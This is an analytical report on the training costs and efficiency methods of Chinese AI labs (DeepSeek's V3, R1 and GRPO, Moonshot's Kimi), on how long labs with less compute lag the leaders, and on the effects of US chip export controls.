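The chip-hours in *DeepSeek-R1* add up to about 147,000, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. DeepSeek used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, the experimental version, and for about 80 hours to train R1. Creating training data took another 5,000 chip-hours. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* mentions only the 80-hour run, which would have cost about $82,000.

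R1's training therefore took only about 5% as many chip-hours as V3's. This fits Amodei's view that reinforcement learning for reasoning still cost little in January 2025. DeepSeek's spending on this stage soon rose. In December 2025, it reported that the compute for V3.2's later training cost more than 10% as much as the initial training.

OpenAI's models show how much this stage can add. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, discusses pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of Kaplan's post by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, lists nearly identical losses of 0.904, 0.904 and 0.902 for GPT-4o, o1 and o3. On Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index, the same models score 127, 142.5 and 149.

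So OpenAI seems to have got from an ordinary language model to o3 almost entirely through later training. That helps explain why a lab with a base model like V3 could get close to o3 without building a much larger one. But the losses don't show how much compute the later training took, and OpenAI may have used far more than DeepSeek did. DeepSeek has not published a cost for R1-0528, the version that came closest to o3.

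The cost of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking is less certain. CNBC reported in November 2025, citing an unnamed source, that the model cost $4.6 million to train. Moonshot's staff replied that this was not an official number and that the cost was hard to quantify because much of it was spent on research and experiments.

The $4.6 million figure is close to what a single training run would cost at DeepSeek's rates. K2 has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.0 × 10^24 operations. At DeepSeek V3's cost per operation, that is $4.8 million. This estimate excludes the reinforcement learning that turned K2 into a reasoning model, so $4.6 million probably covers the base model's training at most.

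### What the figures leave out

DeepSeek said its $5.576 million covers only the official training of V3. The figure excludes salaries, earlier research, and the trial runs that tested different designs and data. It also uses a rental price for the chips instead of the cost of buying and housing them. DeepSeek's R1 figure has similar gaps. For example, it leaves out early experiments with smaller models, which the company ran on older A100 chips, according to TechSpot.

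Experiments could cost more than the final training run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that most compute spending at AI labs goes to experiments. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. If DeepSeek also spent more than half of its compute on experiments, the total for V3 would be over $11 million, excluding salaries.

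Outside estimates of V3's cost run from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. Much of that range could come from differences in what people count. Buying a whole cluster costs many times more than renting it for two months. But the cluster can also be used for later models, so charging its full price to V3 would overstate the cost as clearly as $5.576 million understates it.

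The $294,000 reported for R1 covers only the last stage of its training. News reports, including CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* and one from TechSpot, often compared it with Sam Altman's 2023 remark that training OpenAI's foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. Altman was talking about building the foundation model, so a fairer comparison is with the official runs for V3 and R1, which together cost about $5.9 million. Even that comparison is loose, because Altman didn't give a breakdown and was describing older models.

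### Mixture of experts

V3's largest saving comes from its mixture of experts. A language model is a stack of layers, and most of the parameters in each layer belong to a block that processes one token at a time. Most of V3's layers replace that block with 256 smaller ones, called experts. A router gives each expert a score between 0 and 1 by comparing the token's internal representation with a vector for that expert. Of the 256, only the eight experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores. One more expert processes every token.

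As a result, V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (5.5%) for each token. The other parameters still help, because different tokens go to different experts and the whole model can store far more than its active part could.

The design can fail if the router keeps sending most tokens to the same few experts. The chips holding those experts then become overloaded while others sit idle. Labs usually prevent this by adding a penalty for uneven use during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small adjustment to each expert's score when the router chooses which experts to use. After every training step, it lowers the adjustment for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

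Suppose two experts are candidates for the last of the eight places. The first scores 0.80 but is overloaded, so an adjustment of −0.05 lowers its score to 0.75. The second scores 0.78 and has no adjustment, so the router picks it. The layer then weights that expert's output by its original score, so the adjustment affects only which experts the router picks.

A mixture of experts reduces computation, but all 671 billion parameters still have to be held in memory. DeepSeek spreads the experts across groups of 32 H800s to process users' prompts, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). Tokens then have to be sent between chips to reach their experts, and the H800 transfers data more slowly than the H100. DeepSeek's DualPipe scheduling software lets the chips process some tokens while data for others is in transit.

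### Attention and 8-bit arithmetic

DeepSeek's second saving is in attention, the part of each layer that draws information from earlier text. For every earlier token, an ordinary model stores keys, which it uses to find relevant tokens, and values, which hold the information it takes from them. This store grows with the text and can fill a chip's memory.

V3 stores a compressed version instead, through a method called multi-head latent attention (MLA). If h is the token's internal representation, the model first multiplies it by a matrix that shrinks it to a much shorter vector, c. It later uses two other matrices to recover the keys and values:

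c = W_down h

keys = W_key c

values = W_value c

The model keeps only c and a small extra piece that records the token's position. Training adjusts all three matrices together, so the model learns which information it can discard. MLA shrinks the store by up to 93.3%, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*. At that rate, a 60 GB store shrinks to about 4 GB, so a chip with 80 GB of memory can handle more users at once or longer texts.

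MLA mostly makes a finished model cheaper to run, but it also helps with training a reasoning model, because reinforcement learning requires the model to generate huge numbers of attempts to learn from. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek allowed up to 65,536 tokens per attempt in the later part of training.

DeepSeek also did much of V3's training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the more common 16-bit ones. The smaller numbers take half the memory and move between chips faster, and the H800 can multiply them about twice as fast. But 8 bits allow only 256 different values, so rounding errors can build up and spoil the training.

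The remedy is to scale small blocks of numbers separately. As a simplified example, suppose a computer can store only whole numbers from −127 to 127 and has to store 0.3, 0.5 and 100. If it uses one scale for all three and stores 100 as 127, then 0.3 becomes 0.38, which rounds to zero. If 100 is in a different block, the computer can store 0.5 as 127 and 0.3 as 76, preserving the difference between them.

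It's hard to tell how much time 8-bit training saved. Meta trained Llama 3.1 with 16-bit numbers and, by the same formula as before, got about 330 trillion operations per second from each chip, close to V3's 340 trillion. The faster 8-bit arithmetic may have done little more than make up for the time V3's chips spent exchanging tokens, though V3 would presumably have taken longer to train without it.

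DeepSeek's V3.2, released in full in December 2025, reduces the computation that attention requires on long texts. Ordinary attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the total computation. V3.2 adds a small component, the lightning indexer, that quickly scores the earlier tokens by their likely relevance. The model then runs the full attention calculation on only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens.

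Near the end of a 128,000-token text, a model using DeepSeek's sparse attention attends to one token in 62. The overall saving is smaller because the indexer still scans all the earlier tokens. Short texts gain almost nothing. DeepSeek added sparse attention by training an existing model further, so it did little to cut the cost of the original training, but it made later reinforcement learning and everyday use cheaper.

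### How GRPO scores answers

DeepSeek trained R1 with a reinforcement learning method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Any such method must measure whether an answer was better or worse than expected, because a correct answer to a hard question teaches the model more than a correct answer to an easy one.

An older and widely used method, Proximal Policy Optimization, gets its expectations from a second model that learns to predict the reward. That model can be as large as the one in training, and it takes up memory and compute. GRPO doesn't need it. The model answers the same question several times, and the average reward of the group serves as the expectation:

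advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are. If the model answers a question four times and only the first answer is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer's advantage is (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer's is (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The table shows how these values change with the number of correct answers.

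| Correct answers out of four | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −1.73 |

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A rare success therefore has a stronger effect than a common one. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. A lab can waste a lot of compute on problems that are too easy or too hard.

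GRPO keeps training stable in two ways. It limits how much the model can gain by making an answer more likely in one update, and it penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference copy. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps.

Each training step for R1-Zero used 32 questions with 16 answers each, so the model wrote about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Its final score on AIME 2024 was 77.9% in the revised paper, up from 71.0% in the January version. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to judge the answers, partly because retraining it would have taken compute and partly because a model can learn to exploit its mistakes.

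### Is this efficiency specifically Chinese?

DeepSeek invented MLA and GRPO, but the mixture of experts, which saved the most compute, is an older and largely Western idea. DeepSeek describes its version as a refinement of earlier designs such as Google's GShard, with smaller experts and one that all tokens share. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b also uses a mixture of experts, with about 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters active, an even smaller fraction than in V3.

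Efficiency also varies within each country. Epoch AI thinks that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 are probably inefficient for their size, and guesses the same of Doubao Pro, from China's ByteDance. By contrast, Olmo 3, from the American Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, though training on other models' outputs helped.

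Even if Chinese labs are unusually good at finding efficient training methods, those methods would help them catch up only if American labs couldn't benefit as much. Epoch AI makes this the central test in *Keeping up with the GPTs*. If a new method makes everyone's training twice as efficient, a lab with a tenth of a rival's compute still has a tenth of the rival's effective compute.

Smaller labs might innovate faster because a shortage of chips forces researchers to look for savings, and a failed experiment costs less when the training run is small. A company about to spend heavily on one run has good reason to stick to methods it trusts.

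Epoch AI finds stronger reasons to expect labs with more compute and money to develop better training methods. Researchers need compute to test whether an idea still works at a large scale, and some ideas save more compute the larger the training run is. Richer labs can also pay more, and junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. OpenAI and Google also developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

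That last point is weaker than it looks because, as Epoch AI acknowledges, a well-funded lab could have had a good idea that didn't require its resources. o1 might be an example, given how little compute R1's reinforcement learning took. But there is no sign in the record that smaller labs invent faster.

Copying is a more promising way to catch up, since a lab that copies avoids many dead ends. Epoch AI's example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team built a rival, RoseTTAFold, knowing only the outline of how AlphaFold 2 worked. Epoch AI estimates that the team used about half as much compute. RoseTTAFold was less accurate, though, scoring 80.3% to AlphaFold 2's 90.2% on one measure of structural match.

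Copying also has limits, because a lab that learned a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the rival kept improving. MiniMax and Zhipu's heavy spending on experiments shows that they still have to do their own research. The leaders can copy too, since DeepSeek has published detailed papers and open weights that let any American lab study MLA and GRPO. OpenAI and Anthropic keep most of their methods private, which probably slows Chinese labs more than it slows their rivals.

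The third route Epoch AI describes is training on the outputs of stronger models. Epoch considers this the most helpful of the three, but probably not enough to make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

Anthropic gave further evidence in December 2026 that efficient training isn't unique to China. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the recent gains in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). backslashN noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the count includes reinforcement learning. Because the claim covers only most of the models, the very strongest may have used more.

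Anthropic's upper bound is still about 30 times what V3 took, but an upper bound can't show whose training is more efficient. Anthropic also said that outsiders usually overestimate how much compute its models need. If they also overestimate the compute other American labs use, comparisons based on their estimates make Chinese labs look more efficient than they are.

According to 机器之心, Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. An American lab's advantage may therefore come less from one enormous training run than from the thousands of smaller runs it uses to learn how to improve the next one.

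### How far behind should a lab with less compute be?

Algorithmic progress allows a smaller lab to match a model some time after its release. The question is how long that should take. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls. They use the same kind of score as Epoch AI's index and assume that ability grows with the logarithm of training compute:

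ability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k measures how much a model gains from extra compute, and b measures how good the training methods are. Ho and colleagues estimated an average k of 0.168 from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since the models within each generation differ mainly in size. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To reach the same ability a year later, a lab can therefore reduce ln(compute) by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77, which means it needs about a sixth of the compute (e^1.77 ≈ 6).

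Now suppose a lab has a tenth of the compute that a leader used for some model. It can match that model once better methods have made the training ten times cheaper. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, this takes t years, where 6^t = 10:

t = ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months

If the smaller lab's compute also triples every year, its effective compute grows 18-fold:

t = ln 10 / ln 18 ≈ 0.80 years, or about 10 months

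The result depends heavily on the rate of progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an older estimate of about threefold a year. Ho and colleagues also get about ninefold when they look only at models with the best training methods for their time. The table shows the lag for a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute.

| Growth in efficiency per year | Lag if compute stays constant | Lag if compute triples each year |
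|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 13 months |
| 6 times | 15 months | 10 months |
| 9 times | 13 months | 8 months |

The uncertainty is even wider than this range. Across the three Llama generations, Ho and colleagues' results run from no improvement to 50-fold a year. With no improvement, a lab with constant compute would never catch up, while at 50-fold a year it would need only seven months.

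Chinese labs have mostly done a little better than the 10-month estimate. Epoch AI puts their average lag since 2023 at seven months, and CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind. Kimi K2.5 passed o3's score after a little over nine months. At the sixfold rate, and with compute tripling each year, a seven-month lag would fit a compute gap of about 5.4 times instead of ten. So either the gap in training compute is closer to fivefold, or Chinese labs get almost twice as much out of their compute as the calculation assumes.

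Copying and training on American models' outputs could both account for that extra factor. Faster algorithmic progress could too, but only if efficiency grew about 17-fold a year. That is nearly three times Ho and colleagues' central estimate, though within their range. The calculation can't distinguish between these explanations, and an error of three months is small given such uncertain inputs.

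The tenfold gap is the least certain input. It comes from Epoch AI's comparison of total spending, in which Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, but the formula requires the gap between particular training runs. Epoch AI also estimates a tenfold gap between R1 and o1, with 4 × 10^24 operations for R1 and a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1.

Some of that difference is ordinary progress. Epoch AI takes GPT-4o to be o1's base model, and OpenAI released GPT-4o about seven months before DeepSeek released V3. At sixfold a year, methods improve almost threefold in seven months. The remaining factor of about 3.5 comes from some combination of DeepSeek's own efficiency, any errors in the guess about o1, and R1 being the weaker model.

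The calculation also assumes that both labs learn of new methods at the same time. If the smaller lab learns of each method three months late, its lag grows from about 10 months to about 11. A single large idea can shorten the lag. Reasoning models gave a much bigger boost than most innovations, and DeepSeek worked out how to build one within months, which helped R1 arrive so soon after o1.

Another assumption is that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains why they may not. In a hypothetical example, a mixture of experts saves about 10% of the compute in a tiny training run but 75% in a large one. If many methods work like this, a lab with smaller runs benefits less from them and falls further behind than the formula predicts. Ho and colleagues did not have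 enough data to test for this effect.

Finally, the lag stays constant only if the compute gap does. If the smaller lab's compute triples each year while the leader's quadruples, the gap grows by a third every year and the lag grows by a little over a month. If the smaller lab can't get more chips at all, while the leader's compute still quadruples and efficiency still grows sixfold each year, the lag grows by about nine months a year.

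## Do US chip export controls hold Chinese labs back?

US export controls have probably slowed Chinese labs, mainly by limiting how many experiments they can run and how many users they can serve. The controls have done much less to stop a Chinese lab from training one model as good as o3. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 chips Nvidia designed to comply with the US rules, and several Chinese companies have since obtained about 10,000 better chips each.

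The size of the effect is hard to measure. The US government has tightened and loosened the rules repeatedly since 2022, so no version has had long to work. Chinese labs also have less money than the leading American ones, so they would probably own fewer chips even without controls.

### What each rule stopped

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, restricted sales of advanced chips to China. *A Seismic Shift*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this the most expansive export control action in decades. BIS also wanted to stop China from building supercomputers and making its own advanced chips.

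The rule applied only to chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and how fast a chip exchanges data with others. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both, so Nvidia complied by selling the H800, which has slower connections but does AI arithmetic as fast as the H100. DeepSeek used the H800 to train V3 and R1.

BIS closed this gap in October 2023. It dropped the test of connection speed and relied on computing power, both in total and relative to the chip's size. It measures the total as follows:

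total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 or H800 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. The export limit was 4,800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,400.

| Chip | TPP | Connection speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | Position in China |
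|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | License required since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | Unrestricted until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | 900 | 4,000 | Unrestricted until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | Case-by-case licenses since January 2026 |

The H20 has only 15% of the H100's computing power but faster memory. Training processes many tokens at once, so it depends heavily on computing power. A trained model has to read its active parameters from memory for every token it writes. The H20 was therefore poor for training but good for serving users, especially with reasoning models that write long answers.

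In April 2025 BIS began requiring a license for the H20 and at first refused to give Nvidia one. President Trump later overturned that decision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026). The 2025 edition dates the approval to August 2025, about four months after the restriction began, and adds that the US government was to receive 15% of the proceeds.

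The US government also traded other controls for concessions. In May 2025 BIS told makers of chip-design software that they needed licenses to sell in China. It withdrew the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnet exports to American firms.

The biggest loosening of the controls was allowing sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's computing power. According to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it. BIS had presumed that it would deny such applications, but from January 15, 2026, it reviewed them case by case.

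BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets conditions for exporting advanced chips to China. A chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of what American customers have received, and an American laboratory has to test the chips first. BIS kept its presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites abroad. In November 2025, it reportedly refused a license for a China-specific version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

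The Chinese government became as much of an obstacle to chip sales as the US government. The United States approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to a Reuters story on AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler pressed staff to approve sales faster. But China restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. In November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland.

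The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. At an assumed $25,000 each, that is about 96,000 chips, which fits with several companies having received 10,000. At the same price, 600,000 chips would cost $15 billion. Nvidia may have sold many of them earlier or not yet recorded the sales, or the 600,000 figure may be too high. On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China, but gave no reason.

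### How big is the compute gap?

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent ten times as much in 2025 as two of the smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined, and OpenAI outspent them by even more.

Export controls can't explain all of that difference in spending, because Anthropic also had far more revenue and investment than either Chinese lab. A better measure of the controls' effect would be how many more chips each lab would have bought without them, but nobody has published an estimate.

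Estimates of DeepSeek's chip stock vary widely. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek: The View from China* (2025) translates notes from a closed meeting of Chinese researchers and investors in January 2025. One participant put the stock at 10,000 A100s and possibly 3,000 H800s from before the ban, and rejected a claim by the head of the American company Scale AI that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated the same month that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 A100s, 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s.

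These estimates are closer than they look, because an A100 has about a third of an H800's computing power and an H20 about 15%. Measured in H800s, the Chinese estimate is about 6,000 chips and SemiAnalysis's is about 28,000, which is still about four and a half times as many. Both estimates are consistent with the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used for V3.

In February 2025, Alibaba pledged 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Amazon planned to invest about $100 billion in 2025. Most of the money in both cases was for data centers that serve outside customers, so neither figure measures how much compute the company's own AI researchers had.

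Moonshot has not published a total. In an online Q&A in November 2025, its staff said that they trained on H800s and that American labs had better chips and more of them. Moonshot's model, the best Chinese open-weight model that month, was therefore trained on chips that Nvidia had been unable to sell to China for two years.

Epoch AI guesses, with little confidence, that the overall gap had not changed much by April 2026, though the gap in training compute had grown somewhat. It thinks that American companies' new data centers, some with millions of chips, could soon widen the gap, and that the gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years.

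### Old, smuggled, rented and Chinese-made chips

The best-documented chips in Chinese labs are those bought legally before a rule changed. DeepSeek named its H800s in its technical reports, and its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought about 10,000 A100s before October 2022. These purchases delayed the effect of the controls, because a ban on new sales doesn't take away chips a lab already owns. But those chips become less competitive as rivals buy newer ones.

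There is good evidence that AI chips were smuggled into China, but much less about who used them. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the US restricted H20 exports.

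Smuggled chips are harder to connect to a particular model. Amodei thought some of DeepSeek's chips had very likely been smuggled, while a participant in the meeting ChinaTalk covered said DeepSeek was careful to comply with the controls and had bought no illegal chips. Neither offered proof. Still, the central estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips would correspond to 68 clusters the size of V3's, so smuggling could matter a great deal to a lab with access to those chips.

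**Rented chips.** Until recently, a Chinese company could often rent American chips in another country and use them over the internet instead of smuggling them. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that Chinese firms had used Blackwell chips, which Nvidia can't sell them, in data centers run by Megaspeed and other companies in Southeast Asia. American agencies had been investigating Singapore-based Megaspeed since 2024 on suspicion of diverting chips to China, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026).

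The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited this route by capping the total computing power that most countries could import. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, two days before companies had to comply. BIS instead warned exporters that they might break the law if they knew that a Chinese company would use the chips to train AI models for prohibited purposes. This approach relies heavily on what each exporter knows and on enforcement after a violation.

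According to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the limits on physical shipments. Exporters now need a license if they know a data center will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. BIS also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

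The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), puts the threshold for significant compute at a TPP of 12 million, counted across linked data centers. That is about 760 H200s. The cluster that trained V3 had 2.7 times that much compute. But at the speed DeepSeek reported, 760 H200s could do all of V3's training in about five months and R1's additional training in eight days. The rule would therefore slow a small lab that wanted to copy DeepSeek's work, but would not stop it.

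Data centers that already rent more than this to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from November 19, to get a license. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". The rule is too new to have affected any model released in 2026.

Chinese labs can also buy Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei researchers and their partners showed in 2025 that a system of 384 Ascend 910C chips could serve R1 efficiently, so the chips are good enough to run a large reasoning model. Training such a model on them has been harder, as DeepSeek found with R2.

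Quantity is also a problem. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Even if each had matched an H200, they would have equaled a third of the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in 2026. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, but that plan is weaker evidence than a count of finished chips would be.

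Controls on chipmaking equipment and memory help explain the shortage. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands restrict sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines, and since December 2024 BIS has restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. The controls have gaps. In September 2025 the Chinese memory maker CXMT was developing high-bandwidth memory and could still buy American equipment, because BIS had not put it on its list of restricted companies. In May 2025 BIS concluded that Huawei had probably developed its Ascend chips in violation of US controls and warned that using them could break the law, but it didn't list the factories that made them.

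### Signs of a shortage

If a lack of chips is holding Chinese labs back, some of their models should arrive late, and DeepSeek's R2 is the best-known case. Reuters reported in February 2025 that DeepSeek had planned to release it by early May. In June, The Information reported that founder Liang Wenfeng was unhappy with R2's performance, and that a shortage of H20s could make it hard for Chinese cloud companies to offer the model.

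The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train R2 on Huawei's chips, but that the training kept failing even with Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for serving the model. The newspaper also reported that labeling the data had taken longer than expected.

R2's delay had several causes, and Beijing was partly responsible for the chip problem. The US controls still contributed by giving officials a reason to want an alternative to Nvidia. Meanwhile, DeepSeek released R1-0528 in May, V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December, all with reasoning improvements that might otherwise have gone into R2.

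Another expected sign of a chip shortage is rationed service. In February 2025 DeepSeek stopped customers from adding money to their accounts for several weeks because it was short of servers. In 2026 it charged double for V4.1 Flash at peak hours, as a company might if it had too few chips to meet demand. But American companies ran short too. OpenAI limited image generation in March 2025, and Anthropic introduced weekly limits for heavy Claude users that summer. Demand for a popular product can exceed a company's chip supply in any country, so rationing alone doesn't show that export controls caused the shortage.

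The clearest signs that Chinese labs are held back come from what they have given up. The participants ChinaTalk quoted said DeepSeek's resources were so limited that it had to concentrate on the most promising areas and had set aside work on images and other media. They thought it might do better with 100,000 or 200,000 chips. DeepSeek wrote in its V3.2 report that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute.

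Leaders of Chinese labs mostly agree that chips are a problem. Liang told the Chinese news site 36Kr in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He wasn't looking for investors at the time, so he had little to gain by exaggerating. Justin Lin, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that OpenAI could devote huge amounts of compute to research, while Alibaba used most of its compute to meet customers' demands.

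Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie of Zhipu as saying around the same time that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening. Lab leaders can have reasons to sound pessimistic, such as winning government support or lowering expectations. But Lin's point about research is specific, and it matches Epoch AI's finding that experiments take up most of a lab's compute.

### Training one model, getting there first, and serving it

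A chip shortage has little effect on whether a lab can train one o3-class model. V3 and R1 together took about 2.9 million H800 hours, or 60 days on 2,048 chips. R1 was weaker than o3, so suppose that a full match needed ten times as much. A company with 10,000 chips could still do that in about four months:

29 million chip-hours ÷ 10,000 chips ≈ 2,900 hours ≈ 121 days

DeepSeek, Alibaba and other large Chinese companies could do that, even if it took up much of their computing capacity. So the controls could be holding Chinese labs back without keeping o3-level ability out of China.

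Being first takes much more computing power than catching up, because the lab doesn't know in advance which idea will work. Suppose a useful test of an idea takes 1,000 chips for a month and one idea in 50 succeeds. A lab with 100,000 chips for research can test 100 ideas a month and find about two that work, while a lab with 10,000 can test only ten a month and finds one that works about every five months. Once the larger lab releases a model that uses a successful idea, the smaller one can skip most of the failures.

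The difference in results may be smaller than the difference in chip counts. Participants in a meeting that ChinaTalk covered said that 10,000 chips don't always give much better results than 1,000 when a lab is exploring a new direction, though 100 are too few because each test takes too long. They also warned that methods that save compute on 2,000 chips may not work on 10,000, where keeping the system stable matters more.

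Serving users is the third demand on the chips. DeepSeek reported that on one day in late February 2025 it used an average of about 1,800 H800s to serve V3 and R1, with a peak of about 2,200. The two models generated 168 billion tokens that day. So serving users took about as many chips as training V3 had. DeepSeek also said it moved chips from serving to research at night, when demand fell.

A popular model can therefore slow down work on the next one. If ten times as many people had used R1 in the same way, DeepSeek would have needed roughly 20,000 H800s to serve them. That is most of what SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek had and over three times the Chinese estimate. More efficient models such as V4 Flash help because they can serve more people with the same chips.

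Chinese labs can also get around the limit by releasing open weights. An American company that hosts a DeepSeek model runs it on its own chips, and export controls don't restrict its chip purchases in the US. The controls can therefore make DeepSeek's own service slow or expensive without making its models scarce, although the hosts keep the revenue.

### Have the controls backfired?

Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* is one of the best-known arguments for the controls. He argued that R1 did not show they had failed, because they were meant to stop China from getting millions of chips and could not be expected to keep out a few thousand or even 50,000. He expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything to require millions of chips, cost at least tens of billions of dollars, and arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought smugglers could hide a billion dollars'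 worth of chips but not a hundred billion dollars' worth.

On this view, cheap o3-class models from China are weak evidence about whether the controls work, and the test is whether Chinese labs can keep up when the leading models and the research behind them need far more compute. The slower service and abandoned projects support Amodei's argument. But the evidence that Chinese labs have stayed within a year of the leaders counts against the stronger claim that scarce chips would soon leave them far behind.

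Opponents reply that scarcity has made Chinese labs better. Participants in ChinaTalk's account said that restrictions had made low-cost, efficient models the main path open to China. DeepSeek, for example, wrote special software to work around the H800's slow connections, which it would have had less reason to do with H100s. But much of that work only recovered performance lost to the slower chip, and American labs could also use DeepSeek's more general methods.

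Liang's account also counts against the idea that scarcity had given China an edge in efficiency by 2024. He told 36Kr that the best Chinese labs needed about four times the compute of the best foreign ones to get the same result. Weaker model designs and training methods doubled the compute they needed, and less efficient use of data doubled it again. DeepSeek had clearly improved by the time it released V3, but its progress may have owed as much to good researchers and a known target as to a lack of chips.

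Nvidia's Jensen Huang objected on commercial grounds. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Supporters of this view hope sales will keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips, whereas a ban sends their money to Huawei, which can spend it on developing better chips.

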